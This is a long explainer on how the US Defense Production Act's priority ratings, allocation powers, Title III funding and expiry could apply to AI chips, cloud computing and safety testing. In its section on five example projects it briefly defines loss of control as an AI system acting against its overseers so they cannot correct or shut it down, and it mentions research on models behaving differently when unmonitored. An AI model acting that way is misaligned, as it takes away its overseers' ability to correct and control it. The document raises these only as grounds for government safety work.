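# The Defense Production Act and AI: priority ratings, allocation and Title III funding for computing power and developers

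## What the Defense Production Act is and why it matters for AI

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, control the distribution of scarce goods, and pay companies to produce more of what national defense requires. The Act matters for artificial intelligence because a President might be able to use it to steer computing power, meaning AI chips and the time on them, toward government needs such as safety testing, or away from a training run that looks dangerous. Its money might also pay for safety capacity, meaning the chips, secure facilities, tools and staff needed to test, secure and study AI systems.

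A training run is the sustained computation that produces a new AI model. For the most capable models, it occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, often for months. Safety testers need the same hardware, because testing a large model means running it many times. The Act could affect both uses because it governs who gets scarce goods first. But Congress wrote it to get things built and delivered, and it contains no product safety standards or licensing system. An official worried about a training run would have to use the Act's powers over orders, distribution, money or information.

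### Origins and lapsed powers

The Act descends from two Second World War laws, the First War Powers Act of 1941 and the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which gave the President wide control over American industry. The 1942 law let the President put military contracts ahead of deliveries to private buyers and allocate the materials and facilities needed to fill them. Much of this authority lapsed after 1945. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, President Truman asked Congress for a law to guarantee a prompt supply of military and civilian goods, and the Act became law on September 8. This history comes from *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report.

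*The Defense Production Act of 1950* originally had seven titles. Title I covered priorities and allocations, Title II the requisition of property, Title III the expansion of production, Title IV prices and wages, Title V labor disputes, Title VI consumer and real estate credit, and Title VII general provisions. Congress let Titles II, IV, V and VI lapse before the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953. Consumer credit control ended in June 1952, the powers over prices, wages and labor disputes ended in April 1953, and requisition and real estate credit control ended at the end of June 1953. Congress repealed the four lapsed titles in 2009.

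Their absence limits what a President could do about AI. Without Title II, the Act offers no way to take ownership of a data center or a warehouse of chips, so a President would need authority from another statute. Section 104 also rules out wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution, so officials could not use the Act to cap what cloud companies charge the public for computing time. Because of the Act's old economic powers, the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee still have jurisdiction over it, although most people associate it with the military.

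### The three remaining titles

Title I deals with the supply that industry already has or can already make. Section 101 lets the President require a company to accept a contract that serves national defense, called a rated order, and to perform it ahead of other contracts. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities," which means controlling who may have them or what their owners may use them for.

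Suppose a federal laboratory placed a rated order for 2,000 AI servers. The manufacturer would generally have to accept it and, if it could not deliver both on time, build those servers before an ordinary customer's. An allocation order might instead reserve part of the manufacturer's output for laboratories. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the Defense Department has reported that it includes a rating in virtually all eligible contracts for industrial goods. Civilian agencies use ratings too, and the government used Title I at least 73 times between March 2020 and September 2021 in its response to COVID-19. Congress exempted employment contracts from the priorities power, so the government cannot use a rating to force a company's safety researchers to work for it.

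When industry cannot make enough, Title III lets the President pay to expand its capacity. The President can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, and can have equipment installed in private plants. The President must generally first issue a presidential determination, a written finding that the statute's conditions are met. The money comes from the DPA Fund, a Treasury account.

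Title VII defines the Act's terms, including "national defense", a definition on which the major powers depend. It also lets the government collect information about industry and gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Most of the Act's powers expire on a date set in this title, now December 11, 2026, under the extension in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

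### How the powers reach the agencies

The statute gives these powers to the President, who delegates most of them to cabinet secretaries. The current delegation is in Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed on March 16, 2012. It divides the Title I power by type of resource. The Secretary of Agriculture has authority over food, the Secretary of Energy over energy, the Secretary of Health and Human Services over health resources, the Secretary of Transportation over civil transportation, and the Secretary of Defense over water. The Secretary of Commerce has authority over all other materials, services and facilities.

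Chips, servers and cloud computing fall into that remainder, so Commerce is the central department for AI hardware. Agencies have used its rules for rated orders, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), more than any other department's, and those rules were the model for the rest. Commerce also shares its rating power with other departments, so the Defense Department can place rated orders for industrial goods itself.

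Commerce can give an AI project a rating only after another secretary finds in writing, under section 202 of the executive order, that the program promotes national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that finding for military and space programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other national defense programs. If a civilian program rented cloud servers to test whether new AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, Commerce's rules would govern the order for the servers, but the finding would most likely have to come from Homeland Security. An agency with a good case for priority could therefore be left without it if the responsible secretary declined to act.

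President Trump changed the Act's energy powers twice in 2026, and both changes matter for data centers because of the electricity they use. Section 101(c) of the Act allows priorities and allocations to maximize domestic energy supplies, and until March the President had delegated that power only to the Secretary of Commerce. The order of March 13, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), extended it to the Secretary of Energy. The order also confirmed that agency heads who already hold a delegated power need not ask the President before using it in the national energy emergency that Trump declared in 2025.

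A further White House order of September 8, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), gave the Secretary of the Interior powers alongside the Secretary of Energy. Each now holds powers over the forms of energy in their charge and may act without the other. If they disagree about energy, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if it involves military operations or defense infrastructure. By December, the Department of the Interior had written its own procedures for rated orders and allocation in *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), copying the Energy Department's rules with minor edits. A company that supplies transformers or gas equipment for a data center's power may therefore receive rated orders under more than one department's authority.

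Under Title III, the executive order lets the heads of several agencies make loans, guarantees and purchases, but by law only the President can make the determination required for purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under section 303. The Secretary of Defense manages the DPA Fund. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), this is mainly an accounting job, and the manager does not necessarily decide what the money buys. An AI safety project that wanted Title III support would need a sponsoring agency, money in the Fund and, for a purchase or subsidy, normally a determination signed by the President.

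### The AI supply chain

Companies in several countries handle an AI chip before it trains a model. Nvidia, an American company, designs most accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, though Google designs its own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures most of the advanced ones, chiefly in Taiwan but also in Arizona. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that each accelerator needs alongside it. Server builders such as Foxconn of Taiwan and Dell of Texas assemble the chips into machines. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy these machines in bulk, install them in data centers and rent out time on them. Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on other companies' capacity. Utilities supply the electricity, or the data center's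 owner installs generators on the site. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide what to run on the chips.

The Act binds companies that American authorities can reach, so it has much more force at some of these stages than at others. Nvidia is within reach, and a rated order could change which of its customers receives chips first. But Nvidia owns no chip factory, and the government could not use the Act to compel a plant in Taiwan to make more accelerators or one in South Korea to make more memory. In the short run, Title I can do little more than redistribute the chips that American companies hold or have on order, so a rating that sends chips to a government laboratory makes other buyers wait.

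Title III could add to the supply, but slowly and only in certain places. It supports domestic sources, which in October 2023, when Neenan and Nicastro wrote, meant businesses doing the work in the United States or Canada. Congress added Britain and Australia two months later. Location matters more than the parent company's nationality, so a foreign manufacturer's plant in Arizona could in principle qualify, but its factories in Taiwan could not. Even with funding, a new chip factory takes years to build, far longer than a training run lasts.

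Data centers are the easiest stage for the government to reach. Many of the largest are in the United States and belong to American companies, and because section 101 covers services and facilities as well as materials, its wording does not obviously exclude rented computing time. The machines are already running, so the government would not have to wait for a factory to make them. But they are also in use, so any time a cloud company gave to a federal agency would come from a paying customer or the company's own research.

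The Defense Production Act can reach AI developers as companies, but what the government might want from them differs from anything Truman's officials had to buy. A developer with enough chips can serve a finished model to another customer without building a new one. The government may instead need permission to use the model in a certain way, or a version with different safeguards, and getting priority over other customers provides neither.

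In 2026, the government used the Act most visibly for electricity. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) discusses two of President Trump's April determinations, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure. Funding under such determinations has gone to energy projects in general. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists a gas pipeline, transmission lines and coal plants among the recipients. Data centers may benefit from the extra power, along with other users of the grid.

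Officials have used or threatened to use each of the three titles in matters involving AI, though the link is indirect for energy.

| Date | Title | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | VII | Use: President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. |
| February 2026 | I | Threat: the Defense Department warned Anthropic that it might invoke the Act to obtain the company's AI models on the department's terms. |
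| April 2026 | III | Use: President Trump issued determinations that opened Title III funding to grid, natural gas and other energy projects. |

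## When the powers may be used: national defense, who decides, and expiry

A President can use the Act's main powers only for "national defense", a term Congress has defined much more broadly than its ordinary meaning. The definition covers power plants, disaster relief and counterterrorism. Artificial intelligence does not appear in it, so an AI project qualifies only if it belongs to one of the kinds of program Congress listed.

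### The statutory definition

U.S. Congress placed the definition in section 702 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4552). It covers:

- programs for military production or construction, such as building missiles or bases
- programs for energy production or construction
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign country
- homeland security, which includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States, reduce the country's vulnerability to them, limit their damage and recover from them
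- stockpiling and space programs
- "any directly related activity"
- emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law
- critical infrastructure protection and restoration

The same section defines critical infrastructure as physical or computer systems so vital that their loss would badly damage national security, including economic security and public health or safety.

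In the 1950s, the definition of national defense covered atomic energy but no other kind. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress used a 1975 energy law to add the separate energy power in section 101(c). It later designated energy a "strategic and critical material" and dropped the word "atomic" from the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1994 law added emergency preparedness to the definition, and a 2003 law added critical infrastructure protection and restoration. Congress added homeland security in 2009.

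In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes these additions as part of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that has let administrations of both parties subsidize the industries they favor. A recent use of the energy wording partly supports this complaint. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), President Trump planned to spend up to $150 million on petroleum production, storage and logistics at American refineries. The administration said this would lower fuel prices, though experts were skeptical (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Cheaper gasoline for motorists is a civilian aim, but a refinery produces energy, and the definition does not require that the armed forces use it.

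### Five AI projects under the definition

A model that helps the Army plan supply routes would qualify easily. The servers that run it would support a military program, and even if planning is not itself "production", it is directly related to equipping the forces. Section 702 also defines services broadly enough to include work needed for "other national defense programs and activities", which helps if the Army rents computing time instead of buying machines. But the order must be connected to the defense program, so chips for a developer's public chatbot would not qualify just because the developer also sells a model to the Army.

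There is also a strong case for using the powers to build power lines for commercial data centers, even though private companies would use the electricity. Building a power line is energy construction, and President Trump's April 2026 determination on grid infrastructure treated the grid as essential to national defense. In Section 106 of the Act, Congress designated energy a strategic and critical material but added that the designation gave the President no new power to allocate fuel or electricity or to set their prices. Officials could therefore use the energy wording to get transformers delivered sooner, but they could not rely on that designation to reserve a power plant's output for a data center. The energy wording also provides little support for using the powers on equipment inside the data center, because servers consume energy and do not produce it. If heavy consumption made them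 "directly related" to energy production, an aluminum smelter or any other large factory would also qualify.

Government testing for bioweapon or cyber risk fits other parts of the definition. If a federal laboratory checks whether a new model could help terrorists make a pathogen, it is trying to prevent an attack, which is homeland security. If it checks whether the model could help someone break into a water system, it is protecting critical infrastructure. The infrastructure wording does not depend on who the attacker is, so it covers a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service as well as a terrorist group. Neither phrase would cover tests for every harm that worries the public. Testing whether models discriminate against job applicants, for example, would have little to do with terrorism or critical infrastructure.

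Loss of control is harder to classify as national defense. It means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The homeland security wording fits poorly because there may be no terrorist. Emergency preparedness is more promising because Title VI of the Stafford Act defines a hazard as an emergency or disaster that results from a natural disaster or from "an accidental or man-caused event", which does not require anyone to intend harm. Preparedness under that title includes research, planning and stockpiling supplies for anticipated hazards. A federal program to work out how to contain an AI system that had spread through electric utilities' computers would therefore have two claims to be national defense, as emergency preparedness and as infrastructure protection.

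The case weakens as the work moves further from a particular disaster. Suppose a laboratory wanted 5,000 accelerators to study whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is monitoring them. The results might matter a great deal for preventing loss of control, but the laboratory would have no threatened system to protect and no emergency plan to improve. Officials could reply that preparedness always concerns events that have not happened, and that experts need not agree on the odds. That argument is reasonable, but its success would depend heavily on how much latitude officials and judges gave it. The phrase "any directly related activity" may not help, because Congress attached it to the military, energy and homeland security programs in the definition's first sentence and put emergency preparedness and infrastructure protection in the second.

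A public cloud for academics is the hardest of the five to justify. In 2024 the National Science Foundation began piloting something similar, the National AI Research Resource, to give researchers access to computing power and data. Some of the cloud's users might study security, and their share of the machines could qualify as part of a homeland security program. Others would model proteins or translate medieval manuscripts. An official could cite section 2 of the Act, where Congress found that military production depends on the overall competitiveness of American industry, and argue that better science makes the country stronger, but almost any investment does that. If this were enough, Congress would have had no reason to list programs or to require that related activities be *directly* related to them.

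### How a program gets approval

Section 101 lets the President give priority to contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A program becomes approved once the responsible secretary makes the written finding required by section 202 of Executive Order 13603. Agencies with rating authority may then rate orders that serve the program without a presidential decision on each one. A single finding can support thousands of orders over many years.

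The Commerce Department publishes a schedule of approved programs with its DPAS rules. The homeland security entries include domestic counterterrorism, critical infrastructure protection and restoration, and countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An office that tests models for help with bioweapons might be able to order its servers under an existing program, without waiting for a new finding. A program on loss of control would fit the schedule less clearly. Its managers could try the infrastructure or emergency preparedness entries, or ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to approve a new program.

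The executive order, not section 101, requires the written finding for an approved program, so a President could change the procedure by signing another order. Congress does require findings for some actions. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, for example, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the market. The energy power in section 101(c) applies only if the materials, services or facilities are scarce, critical and essential to energy work, and that work cannot reasonably be accomplished without the power.

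Such findings can be very short. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in which Trump found that conditions existed which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Those words come almost unchanged from section 708 of the Act, which lets the government organize voluntary agreements among companies once the President has made such a finding. A President concerned about AI could use the same sentence. Officials would still be wise to record their evidence in case a company sued.

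### How far courts review the decision

Courts are unlikely to second-guess a President's view of how serious a danger is. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review a President's decision to close a naval shipyard, because the statute left the choice to his discretion. Section 101 has similar wording, letting the President act on what he "deems" necessary or appropriate. A company could argue that the government had exaggerated the risk from its model, but a judge would probably consider that a matter for the President.

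The company would have a better chance arguing that the program was not national defense. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to an agency's reading merely because the wording is unclear. A judge might therefore accept the government's evidence about AI research and still conclude that a general academic cloud falls outside section 702. Under the major questions doctrine, judges may also demand clearer authority from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance.

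The Act leaves room for lawsuits. Section 709 exempts regulations under the Act from the ordinary federal rulemaking procedures and instead requires a public comment period of at least 30 days, which officials can postpone in urgent cases. But the section does not mention the separate provisions that let people challenge agency action in court. Section 707 protects companies from damages when they obey an order that a court later finds invalid, which suggests Congress did not expect courts to uphold every order.

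The best-known litigation under the Act has mostly concerned broken contracts. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over late airliners, and the manufacturer blamed military demand during the Vietnam War. The government had often asked for priority informally, without issuing the ratings that its own rules described. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that such requests could count as action under the Act and excuse delays. The decision suggests that judges may give the executive considerable discretion in how it uses its powers. But the court was not deciding what counts as national defense, since nobody could seriously dispute that supplying the military did. The case would therefore be a weak precedent for the view that judges must accept a novel civilian program as national defense.

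Timing would also favor the government. Under section 706, it can ask a court to order compliance without posting a bond, the security a party seeking an injunction normally provides to cover losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A company could ask the court to block the order, but if the judge refused, the servers might be in a federal laboratory for months before an appeal ended, while the customer who had expected them waited.

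### The DPA Modernization Act

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and change who approves Title III funding. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, sponsored it with two other Republicans and two Democrats (U.S. House of Representatives, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). He introduced it on February 25, and the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for it on March 4 and reported it to the full House on April 15 (wtfvote.us, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

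The most important proposal for AI concerns Title I. The bill lists three situations: a national emergency declared by the President, a natural disaster declared by the President under the Stafford Act, and a public health emergency determined by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Congressional Research Service reads the proposal as a condition on Title I generally, so the President could require priority for government orders only to address one of these situations. On that reading, the Army could no longer rate an ordinary contract for computing time without a relevant emergency. That would be a drastic change for a department that rates nearly all its eligible contracts.

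The text Davidson put forward in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), supports a narrower reading. It lists the three situations in section 101(b), which restricts only control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Ordinary rated orders come from section 101(a), which has no such restriction. A laboratory could therefore place a rated order for 2,000 servers without an emergency. To decide which private buyers across the country could have advanced accelerators, the government would need both the existing findings about scarcity and one of the three situations. Its control could last a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that national defense required it.

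The narrower reading seems better because it follows the placement of the words. Even on that reading, Davidson's text would tighten the rules for ordinary orders a little, because it removes "or appropriate" from section 101(a) and leaves only "necessary". Suppose a testing office could get servers in eight weeks without a rating and three weeks with one. Faster delivery would probably be appropriate, but officials would find it harder to call it necessary unless a developer planned to release the model in the meantime.

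Whichever reading is right, an AI danger could qualify most easily as a national emergency, a term the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and a President could make a similar declaration about a dangerous AI system. The President would have to name the statutory powers he intended to use and renew the emergency each year. Congress could pass a resolution to end it, but would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to overcome a veto. An existing emergency would help only if it matched the problem, because Davidson's text would require officials to use the powers "to address" the emergency. The energy emergency that Trump declared in 2025 might support control over scarce transformers, but it would be a strange basis for restricting a training run over what the finished model might do.

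The two other situations would seldom help. A runaway AI system is not a natural disaster. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could declare a public health emergency over an engineered disease, including one made with advice from an AI model, but by then testing the model would be too late to prevent the first outbreak. The Public Health Service Act does not clearly let the Secretary declare an emergency merely because a new model might someday help someone cause one.

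The bill would also add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. This would strengthen the case for testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, because officials would no longer have to link each test to terrorism. But whether the bill made safety testing easier or harder to supply could depend on where it places the emergency conditions in section 101. If they apply only to control of the civilian market, the broader definition could help even without a declared emergency. If they apply to all of Title I, the testing program would count as national defense, but officials could not rate its orders until somebody declared an emergency.

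H.R. 7688 would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency group that reports on the Act's use. The subcommittee would study how technologies including artificial intelligence and semiconductors affect national defense and how agencies could use them. It would have no power to approve or stop an AI model.

The bill still lacked a Senate companion in mid-August. Davidson had tried another route on June 16, submitting its text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Congress passes such a bill nearly every year, so it is useful for passing measures that might not get a vote by themselves. The House passed the defense bill 216–212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but anything the House adds must survive negotiations with the Senate. In mid-October,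 *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a separate Senate committee version, and the defense bill remained before Congress in early December.

### Expiry and what survives it

Section 717 sets the date when most of the Act expires. Congress has reauthorized parts of the law at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, for periods ranging from a few months to several years. It has occasionally missed the deadline. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again after September 30, 2025, when Congress had passed neither an extension nor the bills to fund the government.

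Congress restored the Act in November 2025, setting it to expire on January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30. Section 2004 of the *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, moved the expiry to December 11. The same law funds much of the government until that day, so a spending dispute could again cause the Defense Production Act to lapse even if few members objected to it. As of December 5, Congress had not enacted another extension.

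A lapse would end some powers and leave others in place:

| Power or provision | After expiry |
|---|---|
| New rated orders and allocations under section 101(a) | Stop |
| New Title III loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Generally stop |
| Contracts and other commitments made before expiry | Continue |
| Energy priorities and allocations under section 101(c) | Continue, under the 1975 energy law |
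| Section 104: limits on wage and price controls, and on orders to assist with chemical or biological weapons | Continues |
| Section 707: protection for companies that obey orders under the Act | Continues |
| Section 708: voluntary agreements among companies | Continues |
| Section 721: review of foreign investments | Continues |

Under the rule for existing commitments, if a laboratory rated a contract for AI servers on December 10, the manufacturer would still have to carry it out after December 11. But the laboratory could not place a new rated order on December 12. If its testers then needed twice as many servers, the laboratory would have to order the rest without priority. The government could still sue over violations that occurred before the lapse.

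A lapse would affect energy projects less. The 1975 law that created the section 101(c) power keeps it in force after the Act expires, unless a later law expressly provides otherwise. The government could therefore still order priority for scarce grid equipment if it made the required findings, but it would lose its general power to do the same for chips. Officials might then be able to speed up a commercial data center's electricity supply but not to reserve any of its computing time for safety tests.

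The Act is less clear about whether the government's power to collect information would survive expiry. Section 705 lets the President use that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but section 717 does not list section 705 among the provisions that survive. The government could argue that Congress plainly intended the power to outlast the rest of the Act, while a developer that did not want to answer questions about its training runs could argue that all of section 705 had expired.

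The armed forces can use other laws if the Defense Production Act lapses. During the 1990–91 lapse, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that relied on the Selective Service Act and other statutes to keep military orders moving. The Selective Service Act lets the President demand prompt delivery of goods for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. It could help the Army get servers for its planning model, but it was not written for a civilian office that wants to test whether a commercial model might help someone attack a water system. That office would have to buy computing power like any other customer or wait for Congress to renew the Defense Production Act.

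## How a priority rating works

A priority rating changes the order in which a company serves its customers. Under section 101(a)(1) of the Act, the President can impose a rated order only on a company he finds capable of filling it. Commerce's rules for industrial goods, the DPAS, are in title 15, part 700, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security updated many of them in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

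### What a rated order must contain

A valid rated order has four elements:

- a priority rating, such as DO-A1
- a required delivery date or dates
- the signature of a person authorized to sign rated orders for the buyer (a typed name is enough on an electronic order)
- a statement that this is a rated order for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS rules

The first part of the rating gives its level. DX orders go before DO orders, and DO orders go before unrated ones. The second part is a program symbol that identifies the approved program the order supports, such as A1 for military aircraft or A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment. The symbol does not affect priority, so a DO-A1 order and a DO-A7 order rank equally. Most rated orders are DO. The Defense Department keeps DX for its most urgent programs. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates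 gave that rating to mine-resistant vehicles for troops in Iraq.

A request for delivery "as soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date, because the supplier needs a specific date to work out whether it must delay other customers' orders. Some government contracts set general terms and leave the quantities and dates to later purchase orders. Each purchase order needs its own delivery date and becomes rated on the day the supplier receives it.

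This detail could matter if the Act expires on December 11. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note on the 2025 expiry, suggests that agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under rated framework contracts they had already awarded, because the Act lets existing contracts continue. A laboratory with such a contract might be able to order more servers with priority after the deadline. But the supplier could argue that, under Commerce's rule, the new order's rating begins only when the supplier receives the order, after the power to issue ratings has ended.

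### When a supplier must accept, must refuse or may refuse

A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. It must give reasons for any rejection. An emergency preparedness order can set a much shorter deadline if it includes an extra statement to that effect. The minimum is six hours when the buyer is responding to a hazard that has occurred, and twelve when it is preparing for an imminent one.

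A supplier must generally accept a rated order. It may not charge more for it than for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms. It also may not refuse the order because it has promised the same goods to an ordinary customer, since the rating is meant to override that promise.

However, the supplier must refuse the buyer's requested delivery date if it cannot physically deliver by then, or if doing so would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher priority that it has already accepted. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet. If several equally rated orders arrive on the same day and the supplier cannot fill them all, it accepts those with the earliest delivery dates and offers later dates to the other buyers.

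The supplier may also refuse altogether on any of five grounds, provided it does not discriminate among customers:

1. The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
2. The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
3. The order is for an item that the company produces, acquires or provides only for its own use, and it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years.
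4. The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply when the buyer is the US government.
5. Accepting or filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order issued under the Defense Production Act, the Selective Service Act or related statutes.

The first ground is easy to apply when a buyer refuses to pay within the supplier's usual 30 days. It is harder to apply when the supplier's standard contract restricts how customers may use the product, because the government might argue that such a restriction is not a term of sale.

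The third ground lets a company reject rated orders for equipment meant for its own use. If it has sold some of that equipment in the past two years, however, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold or the same share of its production, whichever is greater. For example, a company that built 1,000 specialized machines over two years, kept 950 and sold 50 would have to accept a rated order for at least 50 machines. If it now planned to build 2,000, the same 5 percent share would apparently require it to supply 100.

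Section 101 contains none of these grounds, and the rules introduce all five with the words "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The department can therefore order a supplier to accept work it could ordinarily refuse. A company that challenged such an order would have to rely on the statute, perhaps arguing that it was not "capable" of the work or that the government was demanding something other than performance of a contract.

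### Whose order comes first

A supplier must reschedule other customers' orders only if it cannot otherwise deliver a rated order on time. For example, a DX order due in July does not displace a DO order due in June if the factory can finish both on time.

Suppose a company makes ten industrial pumps a week and has promised its next 20 to a chemical plant. The Navy then places a DO order for ten pumps, due at the end of the second week. The company can send the first week's pumps to the chemical plant and the second week's to the Navy. The plant gets its other ten a week late.

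Suppose a DX order for another ten pumps, due on the same day, arrives before work begins. The company can still fill both government orders on time by giving one buyer the first week's output and the other the second's, but the chemical plant would get nothing until the third week. If the DX order arrives after the first ten pumps have gone to the plant, the company can fill only one government order on time. The DX order takes precedence, so the company must immediately tell the Navy that its pumps will be late, and give a reason and a new date.

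When equally rated orders conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. If they are due on the same day, it starts with the order it received first. To fill a rated order, the supplier may have to take goods that are nearly finished or ready to ship from an unrated customer. A buyer can also add a rating to an existing order, and its priority begins when the supplier receives the change.

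### Passing the rating to suppliers

A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it buys the parts, materials and services to fill that order. For example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system places a DO-A3 order for the semiconductors it needs. The chip supplier does the same with its own suppliers, so the rating can reach companies that have never dealt with the government. Contractors may leave the rating off small purchases if they can get the goods in time without it. The limit is $125,000 or half of the government's threshold for simplified purchasing, whichever is greater.

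If a company cannot buy a part in time, it must use any it has in stock. It then has 90 days to place a rated order for replacements, but only at the DO level, even if the original order was DX.

Contractors may not use a rating to get more than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it. They also need special permission to use one to order production equipment or expand their own plants, even if they already hold an urgent rated order.

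American ratings have no legal force abroad, but the Defense Department has agreements with 16 countries, as well as arrangements with Canada, that let it ask foreign companies for priority delivery on its contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Priorities Assistance* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among the 16, but not Taiwan.

### Asking Commerce for help

Special priorities assistance is Commerce's procedure for problems that a rating has not solved. A contractor might use it when a supplier is late, when two rated orders conflict or when the contractor cannot find anyone who sells a part it needs. The contractor applies on Form BIS-999, usually through the agency that placed the order, and the agency forwards the request to Commerce if it cannot solve the problem itself.

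The applicant must show that it needs the item urgently and has made a reasonable effort to get it. Officials may refuse to help a company that wants a better price, an advantage over a competitor or a way around the supplier's usual terms. If they help, they can verify how urgent each order is and decide which comes first. Commerce can also issue a directive, which is a formal instruction to a company and can take precedence even over a DX order.

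Commerce can use the same procedure to authorize ratings for things that contractors may not normally rate. Its examples include production equipment, plant expansion and "computers when not used as production items". A company that sells servers to an agency under a rated contract can use the rating to buy the processors for those servers. It may need to ask Commerce before using the rating to buy servers for its own engineers to use while carrying out the contract.

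Commerce occasionally lets a contractor place rated orders for a government contract it has not yet won. It considers how likely the contractor is to win and how the orders would affect suppliers and other programs. If the government awards the contract to someone else, the contractor that placed the orders pays the cancellation costs.

### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Section 103 makes it a crime to willfully break a Title I rule or order, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In November 2024 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the Act's use across the government, asked Congress to raise the maximum fine to $100,000 because the existing figure dated from 1950 and probably no longer deterred anyone. General federal sentencing law already appears to allow a fine of up to $200,000 for a company convicted of an offense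 of this grade.

Even the higher fine would be small for a large manufacturer. Its executives might worry more about a criminal conviction, or about a court order to deliver the goods, which the government can seek under section 706. Section 103 covers only willful violations, so a supplier that misses a delivery date despite an honest effort has not committed this crime.

Section 707 protects companies from damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule or order under the Act. In the pump example, the chemical plant could not recover damages from the manufacturer for the week's delay caused by the Navy's order. If the manufacturer was already a month behind when that order arrived, it would still be liable for that month's delay.

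The government is unlikely to compensate the displaced customer either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken the buyer's property, so it owed the buyer nothing. A customer who depends heavily on one supplier therefore bears much of the cost of a rating that it has no say in.

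### How often agencies use ratings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted more than 2.5 million ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, an average of about 360,000 a year. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, published in June 2025, divides them by department:

| Department | Priority ratings, fiscal 2018–2024 |
|---|---|
| Defense | About 2.1 million |
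| Energy | 412,204 |
| Homeland Security | 1,536 |
| Health and Human Services | 82 |
| Commerce | 13 |
| Agriculture and Transportation | None reported |

The Defense Department's figure is a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts it awarded each year. A prime contract is one made directly with the government, so the estimate leaves out the rated orders that contractors then placed with their own suppliers. At the Energy Department, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons placed all but four of the ratings.

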